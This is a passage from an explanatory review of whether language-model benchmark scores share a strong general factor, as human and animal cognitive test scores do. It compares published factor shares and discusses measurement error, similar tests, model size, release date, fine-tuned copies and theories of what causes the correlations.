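The data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. For this analysis, Epoch AI used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results for several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest. All the benchmarks had positive weights on the first component. GPQA Diamond had the highest weight, at 0.30, followed closely by tests of programming and competition mathematics.

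Many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five models whose other scores were most similar, giving more weight to the closest matches. This can distort correlations in either direction. An average of five scores has less random error than one real result, which tends to raise correlations. But if only strong models have been tested on a hard benchmark, the weak models are given scores averaged from the least capable of the strong ones. This hides much of the difference between weak and strong models and lowers correlations.

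Epoch AI does not explain why its share is lower than in other studies. One likely reason is that its benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks than those in most other studies of language models. Besides the usual questions and programming problems, they include understanding videos, designing objects with computer-aided design software, operating a desktop computer and building a factory in a video game.

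Variety may not fully explain why the first component's share was only 50 percent. Epoch AI separately reports median correlations between pairs of benchmarks of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, which suggest a higher share. If the average correlation were about 0.7, the first component of a complete score matrix would account for at least 70 percent of the variance. The reported figures are medians rather than averages, and the two analyses may cover different models and benchmarks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the handling of missing scores lowered the share. The 50 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence about the strength of the general factor than a result from complete data would be, though it still shows that a very high share is not inevitable.

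Epoch AI calls the second component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component has positive weights for working in a simulated company (0.42), operating a desktop computer (0.35) and building factories in the game Factorio (0.33). Its largest negative weights are for questions about videos (−0.35), a test of visual reasoning (−0.28) and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems (−0.26).

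This pattern fits the view that Anthropic concentrated on agentic work, and Epoch AI takes it as a sign that benchmark scores reflect more than general capability and noise. But the component only just reached the level expected from random data. Filling in missing scores from similar models could also have exaggerated it, because the models most similar to one version of Claude may often be other versions of Claude.

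### Single questions instead of whole tests

Researchers can also run the analysis inside one benchmark, treating each question as a separate test. The resulting shares can't be compared with those above, because one right or wrong answer is a much noisier measure than a score from hundreds of questions.

In *BenchScope* (2026), the first principal component accounts for 50.5 percent of the variance in SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, but only 16.5 percent in BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. A second component in BigCodeBench, which accounts for 3.8 percent, separates models that specialise in programming from general-purpose ones. Even the 16.5 percent figure is compatible with a precise total score. If questions had an average correlation of 0.165 and shared only a general factor, a total over 100 of them would have an omega hierarchical of 0.95.

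This effect of length also explains the high omega hierarchical reported for Humanity's Last Exam. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether the exam's eight subject areas measure different abilities. They gave its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models and kept the 29 with nearly complete results. They then removed 85 questions that every model got wrong, which left 428. They report an omega hierarchical of 0.998, which they interpret to mean that a single general factor accounts for 99.8 percent of the common variance.

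The formula they used gives a value close to 1 for almost any long test. Unlike the usual formula for omega hierarchical, it has no term for group factors, so a high value doesn't show that group factors are absent. With 428 questions, loadings of only 0.3 would give 0.98, whether or not the subjects formed group factors. The loadings are also uncertain, because each comes from the right and wrong answers of only 29 models.

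Sharma and colleagues' comparison of subjects is better evidence. For each pair of questions, they subtracted the correlation that the general factor predicts from the actual correlation. The average remainder was −0.462 for questions from the same subject and −0.466 for questions from different subjects. A model that answers one chemistry question correctly is therefore hardly more likely to answer another correctly than its general level would suggest. However, the models got only 17 percent of answers right on average, and some of those were probably guesses, so noise could hide real differences between subjects.

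### The published shares compared

The table below leaves out the analyses of single questions and adds a broad human battery for comparison. Where a study reports only a component share, the last column gives the highest average correlation consistent with it. All the language-model results except Epoch AI's point to correlations well above the human value. The lowest of these, 0.56, comes from the varied tasks in HELM, and the 0.84 comes from two batteries of very similar tests.

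| Study | Models | Tests | Statistic | Share of variance | r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 23 | Common factor | 85% | 0.84 (rank) |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Common factor | 85% | 0.84 (rank) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three rotated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, bifactor model | 66% | 0.73 |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard sample | 19 | First eigenvalue | 62% | 0.64 (rank) |
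| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Common factor | 75% | 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component | 90% | At most 0.88 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 configurations | 12 | Principal component | 79% | 0.79 (rank) |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | First eigenvalue | 82% | At most 0.78 |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal component | About 50% | Below 0.5 |
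| People, broad battery | – | 12 | Principal component | 45% | 0.40 |

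## Measurement error and the choice of tests

Language-model benchmarks are more precise than most human tests, and many of them closely resemble one another. Both facts raise the correlations between benchmarks, but together they probably explain only part of why the general factor is stronger in language models than in people. In animals, measurement error is so large and so poorly known that the strength of the underlying general factor remains uncertain.

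### How error weakens correlations

A test score combines a stable part, called the true score, with random error from things like lucky guesses and lapses of attention. Reliability is the proportion of the variance that comes from true scores. Random errors on one test are unrelated to those on another, so they don't make the two sets of scores rise and fall together. But they widen the spread of scores on each test. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by that spread, so the correlation falls. To estimate the correlation between the true scores, researchers reverse the effect:

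corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Spearman checked this correction with his two shooters. If both tests have a reliability of 0.80, the formula divides the observed correlation by 0.80, so a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.50. The formula also implies that two tests with a reliability of 0.80 should correlate at no more than about 0.80, even if they measure the same ability.

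The table applies the correction to the average correlation (r̄) in each population, treating all the tests in a battery as equally reliable.

| Population | Observed r̄ | Reliability | Corrected r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| People | 0.475 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| People | 0.475 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Animals | 0.185 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.185 | 0.15 | 1.23 (impossible) |

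### Language models and people

The median reliability of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used is 0.97. They measured internal consistency, which is how well the results from different parts of a test agree. For people, they cite an average of 0.88 from the manual of the WAIS-IV, the Wechsler intelligence test for adults, but think that 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Correcting for measurement error narrows the gap between language models and people from 0.26 to 0.21 if human tests have a reliability of 0.88, and to 0.14 if it is 0.78.

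Using the median reliability makes the correction for language models too small, because a few of their tests are much less reliable than the rest. Two of the short mathematics tests have reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.72. Correcting each correlation with the reliabilities of its own two tests raises the average to about 0.80. The gap is then 0.19 to 0.26, so measurement error explains at most about a quarter of the original gap.

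Longer tests are usually more reliable, because errors on separate questions partly cancel out. Doubling the length of a test with reliability *r* should raise its reliability to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), for example from 0.80 to 0.89. The median language-model test had about 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't have the changing moods and physical states that make human performance less consistent. Before the main analysis, they removed some questions that models with higher scores on the rest of the test were no more likely to answer correctly, which would also have raised reliability.

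Short tests can also be reliable, though. Their two history tests had only 44 and 48 questions but reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) reports reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 across 591 models for versions of HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K with about 60 questions each. However, the short versions correlated with the full ones at only about 0.90, and two tests this reliable should correlate at 0.97 or more if they measure the same thing. Either the choice of questions slightly changed what the tests measure, or internal consistency overstates their reliability.

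Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests have an average reliability of 0.87, about the same as the WAIS-IV figure, and language models' scores on them had an average correlation of 0.63. If the true reliability of the human tests is nearer 0.78, people's scores on tests as reliable as these six would have an average correlation of about 0.53. Scores therefore correlate more strongly in language models than in people, even when the models' tests are not unusually reliable.

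### The uncertain correction for animals

The animal reliabilities in the table come from *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Maxime Cauchoix and colleagues. Repeatability is the proportion of variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between individuals rather than variation within each individual. The meta-analysis combined 213 estimates. Some compared an animal's results on the same task at different times, and others compared its results on different tasks meant to measure the same ability, such as telling colours apart on a touchscreen and on solid objects.

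Average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on the type of comparison and on whether the analysis adjusted for test order, age and sex. Individual estimates ranged from below zero to nearly 1. Correcting the animal r̄ of 0.185 for measurement error, with the averages as reliabilities, gives values from 0.66 to 1.23. The upper value is impossible as a correlation, and it arises because tests with a reliability of 0.15 should not correlate above 0.15.

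Repeatability is only a stand-in for reliability. If an animal learns or matures between two tests, this real change counts as error. Different tasks may also measure different abilities, which lowers repeatability even if each task is precise. But a lasting trait such as strong motivation can raise repeatability without making a task a better measure of cognition.

Estimates of measurement error can depend heavily on the time between repeated tests. Ashton, Thornton and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance*, tested the same wild Australian magpies in 2015 and 2018 on inhibitory control, spatial memory, learning which of two shades marked food, and learning the reverse rule. Repeatability was 0.81 to 0.98 over two weeks but only 0.28 to 0.60 over three years. In 2015 the first principal component accounted for 65 percent of the variance, so the average correlation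 between tests, r̄, was at most 0.53. Dividing this by the average two-week repeatability to correct for measurement error gives 0.57, while dividing by the average three-year repeatability gives 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation.

The magpies' r̄ may also be higher than in a broad human battery, so animals may not always have weak general factors. But two of the four tasks used the same coloured lids, and the other magpie study implies an r̄ of at most 0.22. Test performance in other birds is also more repeatable than the meta-analytic average. *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)* reports between-year repeatabilities of 0.36, 0.51 and 0.65 for three tasks in a New Zealand songbird.

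A better approach is to separate measurement error from real change within one study. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested 43 captive great apes every two weeks for a year and a half. The apes had to follow a person's gaze, find food in a rattling cup, infer that food was in the other cup when a shaken one was silent, choose seven pieces of food over five, and wait for a larger reward. The researchers split each session's trials in half and estimated how precisely each half measured an ape's ability at that time.

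For most of these tasks, scores from half a session had a reliability of about 0.75, which implies about 0.86 for a full session. The task of choosing the larger quantity was less reliable, at about 0.5 for half a session. After correction for measurement error, several of the abilities correlated substantially, but gaze following was mostly unrelated to the others. Correcting for error therefore does not always reveal a strong general factor.

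If the tests behind the average of 0.185 were as reliable as the better ape tests, correcting for measurement error would raise it only to about 0.22. If their reliability were close to the average repeatability, the corrected value could be 0.66 or more. The existing animal data therefore cannot show whether the general factor is weak or is strong but hidden by unreliable tests. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* similarly argues that tasks that measure the same ability can correlate weakly if they are unreliable.

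*Assessing Reliability, Heritability and General Cognitive Ability* (Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues, 2005) suggests that shortening tests can have a large effect on the measured strength of the general factor. In the first study, 84 mice took four kinds of task, and the r̄ was 0.21 and the first-component share 41 percent. A second study, with 167 mice, used shortened versions of several tasks and added three others. The r̄ fell to 0.07 and the share to 23 percent.

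Some of the fall came from the added tasks, since the second study's share was 31 percent with only the original four. The first study also included both sexes, and adjusting for sex lowered its share from 41 to 36 percent. The remaining fall, from 36 to 31 percent, corresponds to a drop in the highest possible r̄ from 0.15 to 0.08. Reliability was also lower in the second study. For errors in one maze, it was 0.84 and 0.74 in the two groups of the first study, but only 0.56 and 0.31 in the second.

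### How similar tests raise correlations

Correcting for measurement error cannot remove the effect of using very similar tests. A mouse that is unusually keen to escape from water, for example, will tend to do well in every water maze, however well it learns. Galsworthy and colleagues collected earlier mouse studies and noted what motivated the animals in each. r̄ was 0.36 to 0.40 in three samples where all the tasks relied on the same motivation, and 0.12 to 0.22 in three samples with mixed motivations.

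The pigeon battery has a similar weakness. Flaim and Blaisdell acknowledge that using a touchscreen and a food reward throughout could have produced similar results across tasks.

Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve language-model tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Five of the MMLU tests, covering history, ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.99. These near-duplicates and a second group, HellaSwag and Winogrande, raise the average correlation (r̄). Keeping only one test from each group would lower r̄ from 0.73 to about 0.64.

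Ilić and Gignac compare the language models with humans on the Wechsler verbal tests, which correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60. Whether this comparison answers this objection seems to depend on measurement error. If the human tests have a reliability of 0.78, correcting for measurement error raises their correlations to between 0.71 and 0.77, which closes the gap with the language models' 0.75. If the reliability is 0.88, the corrected correlations are only 0.63 to 0.68.

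But this compares a purely verbal human battery with a language-model battery that is almost half mathematics. The table below separates the five mathematics tests from the seven tests of language and knowledge. The human figures are averages from the 122 batteries that Niileksela and colleagues collected, corrected for measurement error with reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.78. The language-model figures are corrected with each test's own reliability.

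| Tests compared | Models, observed | Models, corrected | People, observed | People, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with mathematics | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Language and knowledge with each other | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Mathematics with language and knowledge | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49–0.55 |

Mathematics tests correlate with each other about as strongly in language models as in people. The correlation of 0.91 for language and knowledge tests is much higher than the human value, but this may be because some of the tests are near-duplicates. Near-duplicates are a less plausible explanation for the correlation between mathematics and the other tests, because the subjects are clearly different. That correlation is 0.71 in language models after correction, and at most 0.55 in people, so being good at mathematics is a stronger sign of being good at language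 and knowledge in a model than in a person.

The shared benchmark does not seem to explain this difference either. GSM8K is not part of MMLU and has models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, but its average correlation with the seven language and knowledge tests was still 0.69. The lowest correlation in the battery, 0.35, was between two tests that both took their questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section.

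Adding visual and memory tests could still lower r̄ for language models. In people, adding them to a battery of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests lowers r̄ from about 0.49 to 0.40. A proportional fall would take language models from 0.73 to about 0.60. Their weaknesses in visual tasks could make the fall larger, but a text-only battery cannot show by how much.

### Floors, ceilings and leaked questions

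A test that is too hard or too easy can distort correlations even if it is reliable. Half of the 591 models answered fewer than 9 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly, so the test barely separates the weaker models. HellaSwag has the opposite problem, with many models bunched at high scores and a median of 82 percent. GSM8K therefore mainly separates strong models and HellaSwag weak ones, which probably helps explain why the two tests correlate at only 0.58.

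Floor effects can also raise correlations. Suppose half the models can only guess on two multiple-choice tests and score around 25 percent on both, while the other half score around 80 percent. If the standard deviation within each half is 8 points, the correlation across all the models is 0.92, even if the two scores are unrelated within each half. The history tests may have this problem. Their scores are flatter than a uniform distribution, which suggests one cluster of low scores and another of high ones.

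Time limits create similar problems in animal experiments. A mouse that never solves a maze gets the maximum time on every trial, so its results look perfectly consistent. In one group of 40 mice, Galsworthy and colleagues found that excluding those that had failed any trial lowered the reliability of maze times from 0.96 to 0.87. Time limits can also make results less repeatable, because they give the same time to animals that would have finished at different times.

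A language model's training text may also contain the test questions. If a developer trains a model on the questions from one benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark rises while its other scores stay the same, which tends to weaken the correlations between benchmarks. If only some developers train on material from many benchmarks, their models' scores rise on all of them, which tends to strengthen the correlations. The reliability correction cannot fix either problem, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them consistently.

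## How differences in model size, date and ancestry raise the correlations

Samples of language models include models that differ enormously in size and were released years apart. Larger and newer models tend to do better on every test, which strengthens the correlations between tests. Removing the effect of size or release date lowers the average correlation (r̄) by about 0.05 to 0.2. In most data sets, r̄ still stays above the human value of about 0.40, so these differences explain part of the gap between models and humans, but probably not all of it.

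### The mixing formula

The formula for children of mixed ages applies to any difference that moves all of a member's scores up or down together. It can also be written in terms of the variance that this shared difference adds. Suppose that every test has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at *r*. If the shared difference has a variance of *k* and is unrelated to the original differences, the variance of each test rises to 1 + *k*. The covariance of each pair (the correlation before dividing by the spread of the scores) rises from *r* to *r* + *k*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the new correlation:

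correlation in the mixed sample = (*r* + *k*) / (1 + *k*)

If *r* is 0.45 and *k* is 1, the result is 1.45 / 2 = 0.725, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for language models. People's test scores would therefore correlate about as strongly as language models' scores if a shared difference, such as age among children, doubled the variance of each test.

The shared difference can also be a gap between two groups instead of a gradual trend. If the groups are equally large and their averages are two standard deviations apart on every test, *k* is again 1. A sample of one weak and one strong family of models could then have an r̄ of 0.725 even if r̄ was only 0.45 within each family.

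The close match with 0.73 shows only that mixing could explain the gap. Mixing would explain it only if the shared difference accounted for 51 percent of the variance on each test when *r* is 0.45, or 55 percent when *r* is 0.40.

### Model size

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values that are set during training. The 1,232 models in Ilić's sample had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, with a median of 13 billion, and size correlated with the general factor at 0.48. In the later sample of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54, or 0.62 using ranks.

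They estimate that size accounts for about 25 percent of the variance in the general factor. A single common factor accounts for about 73 percent of the variance in their tests, so if size affects scores only through that factor, it accounts for 0.25 × 0.73, or about 18 percent, of the variance on each test. Running the mixing formula backwards then gives the average correlation among models of equal size:

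(0.73 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.67

This calculation assumes that size affects every test equally and that scores rise with size in a straight line. The second assumption is clearly wrong, because general ability rose fastest between about 100 million and 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. A straight line therefore misses some of the effect of size. Using the rank correlation of 0.62, which doesn't assume a straight line, lowers r̄ to about 0.62. To bring r̄ down to 0.45, size would have to correlate with the general factor at about 0.84.

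The assumption of equal effects is also a simplification. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of size accounts for 81 percent of the variance in how many facts models have memorised but only about 50 percent of the variance in their linguistic competence. If the two skills correlated at 0.45 among models of the same size, mixing sizes would raise the correlation to about 0.78. If size instead accounted for the average of those two percentages in both skills, the correlation would rise to 0.81, so unequal effects reduce the increase only slightly.

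A more serious limitation is that parameter count measures scale only partly. Models also improve with more training text, and a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on little. Ilić and Gignac could not find the amount of training text for enough of their models, so the total effect of scale may be larger than their correlations indicate.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

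Kearns argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores is largely a proxy for model size. His sample had 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, with scores on 19 tasks. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and rises with the logarithm of size. Size accounted for anywhere from 12 percent of the variance in scores (on a logic puzzle about who is lying) to 52 percent (on a task about humorous misspellings of names).

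He then subtracted the curve's predicted score from each model's actual score and correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62 percent of the total variance) to 9.34 (49 percent). The mixing formula gives the same fall in r̄ if size accounts for about 31 percent of the variance on each task, which is within the range he found. If size also accounted for 31 percent of the variance on Ilić and Gignac's tests, removing its effect would lower their r̄ from 0.73 to about 0.61.

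Kearns also included model size in the factor analysis. In his structured capabilities model, each factor depends on the logarithm of the language model's size, and the scores depend on the factors. The dominant factor disappeared when he fitted this model to his transformed scores, and he concludes that it was illusory.

The results don't fully support this conclusion, since the dominant factor also disappeared from the transformed scores when he left size out. The structured model also leaves size in the factors. Size accounts for 38, 55 and 42 percent of the variance in the three largest factors, so a language model that scores highly on one tends to score highly on the others.

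His prediction test is evidence against the idea that the general factor is only size. He hid each task in turn, fitted his methods to the weakest 80 percent of models on that task, and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 when he used size alone, 1.47 with five principal components of the other tasks and 1.16 with the structured model's factors. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but both did much better than size alone, so scores on other tasks carry information about a model beyond its size.

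Size may matter more in some other samples. According to Kearns, the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, and the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with the comprehension factor. If that factor stands in for the general factor, removing the effect of size would lower the sample's r̄ from 0.56 to about 0.39, the human value. But an estimate from 29 models is very uncertain.

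### Release date

Developers often don't publish the size of their leading models, but release dates are public. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores over time. Scores rose by 9 (MMLU) to 34 (MATH) percentage points a year, and date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance. He then subtracted the trend from each score to show how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date.

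All ten correlations between the detrended scores were positive, with an average of 0.71. The first principal component accounted for 77 percent of the variance, down from 90 percent, and still passed parallel analysis. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an r̄ of 0.82 before detrending, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. A 90 percent share implies an r̄ of about 0.87 for these five benchmarks, so detrending had a larger effect than his comparison suggests. The mixing formula gives a fall from 0.87 to 0.71 if date accounted for a little over half the variance on each benchmark, which is consistent with his trend lines.

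The newest data, the July 2026 scores in *One Capability or Many?*, show a similar pattern. Release date accounts for about half the variance in their first factor. Removing the linear trend in release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-percentage-point rise to a 33-point drop. The drop was 24 points when the analysis used only one version of each model. The paper does not report the adjusted r̄, but applying the earlier size calculation to release date gives about 0.65, down from 0.79.

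The effects of date and size also overlap, because later models tend to be larger. For 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), removing the effect of date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, while removing both effects lowered it by 9.3 points. Adding separate corrections for size and date would therefore count some of the same variance twice.

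The table compares the average correlations before and after each adjustment. Two of the adjusted values are estimates from the mixing formula.

| Data | Removed | r̄ before | r̄ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 591 models | Size | 0.73 | 0.62–0.67 (estimate) |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | 0.64 (rank) | 0.48 (rank) |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Date | About 0.87 | 0.71 |
| *One Capability or Many?*, 96 configurations | Date | 0.79 (rank) | About 0.65 (estimate) |

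Adjusting for release date also removes real progress. A model from 2026 is better than one from 2023 because its developers had better methods, more data and more computing power. The adjusted figures show how strongly abilities correlate among models of the same date, not across the whole history of the technology. Age norms similarly limit the comparison to children of the same age.

### Results by period

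Another way to reduce the effect of date is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer divided 22 models into four periods and analysed their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | r̄ | Principal-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
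| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |
| All periods together | 22 | At most 0.91 | 93% |

The share is higher for all the models together than for those from any single period, as the mixing formula predicts when later models are better at everything.

Krakauer interprets these results as showing that the general factor was strongest while every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and that it weakened once companies began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and programming.

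The last figure, 64 percent, is very weak evidence for this. It comes from only four models, and the eigenvalues published with it can't be right. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for four tests must add up to four. A share of 64 percent makes the first eigenvalue 2.56, and Krakauer reports a second of 1.88, so the first two alone add up to 4.44.

The likely cause is that the formula for standardising the scores divides by the number of models, while the formula for the correlations divides by one less than that number. With four models, this makes every eigenvalue a third too large. Correcting it reduces the second eigenvalue to 1.41 and the sum of the first two to 3.97. For the two middle periods, the second eigenvalues in his appendix are smaller than those in his main table by about the amount this mismatch would produce. The mistake doesn't affect his percentages, because it inflates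 every eigenvalue by the same proportion.

Even so, chance could easily produce a share of 64 percent. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on these four tests, the first component reached 64 percent about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models. He accepts that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the second dimension in this period only suggestive.

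The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, has somewhat better support, because the general factor passed parallel analysis in both periods. But the samples had only eight and seven models, and with so few, the correlation between a single pair of tests could easily fall from 0.90 to 0.73 by chance.

Krakauer argues that time can't explain this fall, because models within a six-month period have almost no time trend. But the period with the 92 percent share lasted 13 months and included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his 19 models, and GPT-4, which scored 58 on a scale where the best model scored 100. A wider range of ability in that period could have raised its correlations. Recent models' scores also bunch together near the top of several of these benchmarks, which could have lowered the later correlations.

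### Fine-tuned copies and shared ancestry

Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies, meaning that someone took an existing base model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and trained it a little more. Of the 25 example models that Ilić picked at random from his sample, three have Llama 2 in their names.

A fine-tuned model usually inherits much of its ability from its base. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The performance of the two correlated closely across several model families and sizes. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one model therefore provide less evidence about how abilities go together than twenty unrelated models would.

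If a sample contains ten exact copies of each model, the correlations stay the same, but the sample looks ten times as large as it is. Standard errors are therefore too small, and weak factors may look well established.

Copying some models more than others can change the correlations. If most of the copies come from one weak base and one strong base, the difference between the two families accounts for most of the variation in the sample and raises the correlations. The correlations may fall if nearly all the copies come from a single base, because the models then differ little in general ability.

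Fine-tuning can also weaken the correlation between two abilities. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes ten versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original answered 63 percent of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K correctly, but the fine-tuned versions answered only 14 to 41 percent. Arithmetic scores would correlate less with other test scores on a leaderboard with many such models, because the drop depends on the training each version received.

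To test whether near-duplicates explained their result, Ilić and Gignac removed them in stages, reducing the sample from 3,862 models to 2,680, 2,415, 1,599 and 591. The last three samples gave very similar results, so near-duplicates do not seem to be responsible for the strong general factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, keeping only one version of each model even raised the first factor's share of the common variance, from 74.5 to 90.2 percent.

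Removing near-duplicates doesn't remove all shared ancestry, because two models can descend from the same base and still score differently enough to stay in the sample. It also doesn't narrow the range of sizes, since a small and a large model from the same family would usually both remain.

### The closest human and animal samples

A large leaderboard most resembles a group of animals from several related species. Model families correspond to species, and fine-tuned versions correspond to individuals. Much of the variation is between families, as it was between species in Amici and colleagues' study of seven primate species. Krakauer's smaller set of major releases is closer to the primate comparison by Reader and colleagues, which had one row of data per species. In that comparison, adjusting for shared ancestry lowered the component's share of the variance from 65 to 53 percent. No one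 has made the equivalent adjustment for a full family tree of language models.

The human sample most similar to a set of language models is a group of children of many ages who take the same tests and whose scores are not adjusted for age. Most comparisons between people and language models use figures from samples like the Wechsler ones, which are a poor match because they are representative and age-normed.

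Model size is less like age in one respect, because a finished model doesn't grow as a child does. Ilić instead compares it with human brain size, which correlates with intelligence at 0.24. Psychologists don't control for brain size when they calculate the human general factor, but doing so would lower a human r̄ of 0.45 only to about 0.44, so controlling for size only in the language models should bias the comparison little. The largest model in his sample also had 180,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, a far wider range than that of adult human brains.

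A set of models with similar sizes, similar release dates and separate origins would be a closer match to an age-normed human sample. Krakauer's group of models from April to September 2024 comes closest on release date, and its r̄ of 0.73 is well above the human value. But with only seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96.

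## What could cause the correlations in each population

A general factor can account for the same large share of the variance whether it comes from one cause that affects every test or from many separate causes. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the correlations in people: a single underlying capacity, small processes that several tests share, abilities that strengthen one another as they develop, and overlapping processes of attention and control. Choosing between them requires evidence other than test scores. Such evidence is plentiful for people, patchy for other animals and scarce for language models.

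### A single common cause

Spearman thought people differ in a general mental energy, which they use for every intellectual task. Later researchers who also favored a common cause, including the American psychologist Arthur Jensen, looked for something easier to measure, such as how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information.

If the correlations have a common cause, the general factor resembles temperature, which makes the readings of several thermometers rise and fall together. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast this with an economic index, which summarises how well many companies are doing but causes none of their success. They object that after a century of research, supporters of a common cause still don't agree on what it is. Jensen described it only as "a biologically based variable".

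### Many small causes

Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on many small elements, which he called bonds. They could be inherited traits, pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds.

For example, suppose there are only four bonds, people's strengths on them are unrelated, and each bond has a variance of 1. Each test score is the sum of a person's strengths on three bonds, and each test leaves out a different bond. The last two columns give two people's scores relative to the average. Anna is 3 points above average on bond 1, Ben is 3 points above average on bond 4, and both are average on the other bonds.

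| Test | Bonds used | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Puzzles | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Vocabulary and arithmetic share two bonds, so their covariance is 2. Each test has a variance of 3, so the correlation is 2/3, or 0.67. All six pairs of tests have this same correlation, so a single common factor fits the correlations perfectly. It accounts for 67 percent of the variance, about the same as the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's language models. The first principal component accounts for 75 percent. Yet no bond contributes to all four tests, and Anna and Ben have the same total score with no strengths in common.

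Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, gives Thomson's general formula. If one test draws at random on a fraction *p*₁ of all the bonds and another on a fraction *p*₂, their expected correlation is:

correlation = √(*p*₁ × *p*₂)

Tests that use 64 and 36 percent of the bonds should correlate at 0.48. A common cause with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 gives the same correlation, because the square root of each fraction acts like a loading. The formula therefore produces the orderly pattern that impressed Spearman in his table of school subjects. Thomson concluded that the general factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares a modern version of his model with Spearman's and finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain very differently.

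Tredoux thinks Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to explain away. Bonds produce correlations only if they are useful in many different tests, so a store of bonds is general ability divided into parts. This fairly describes the four-bond case, where each bond helps with three of the four tests. But it still matters whether general ability is one thing or many, because a search for the single biological basis of intelligence could succeed only if it is one thing. Tredoux also points out that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, and that Thomson never explained how the mind would organise its bonds to solve them.

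Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised more specific objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem nearly identical. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, but losing widely shared bonds should impair many. *Network Models* questions whether the evidence for these objections is robust.

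### Abilities that help one another grow

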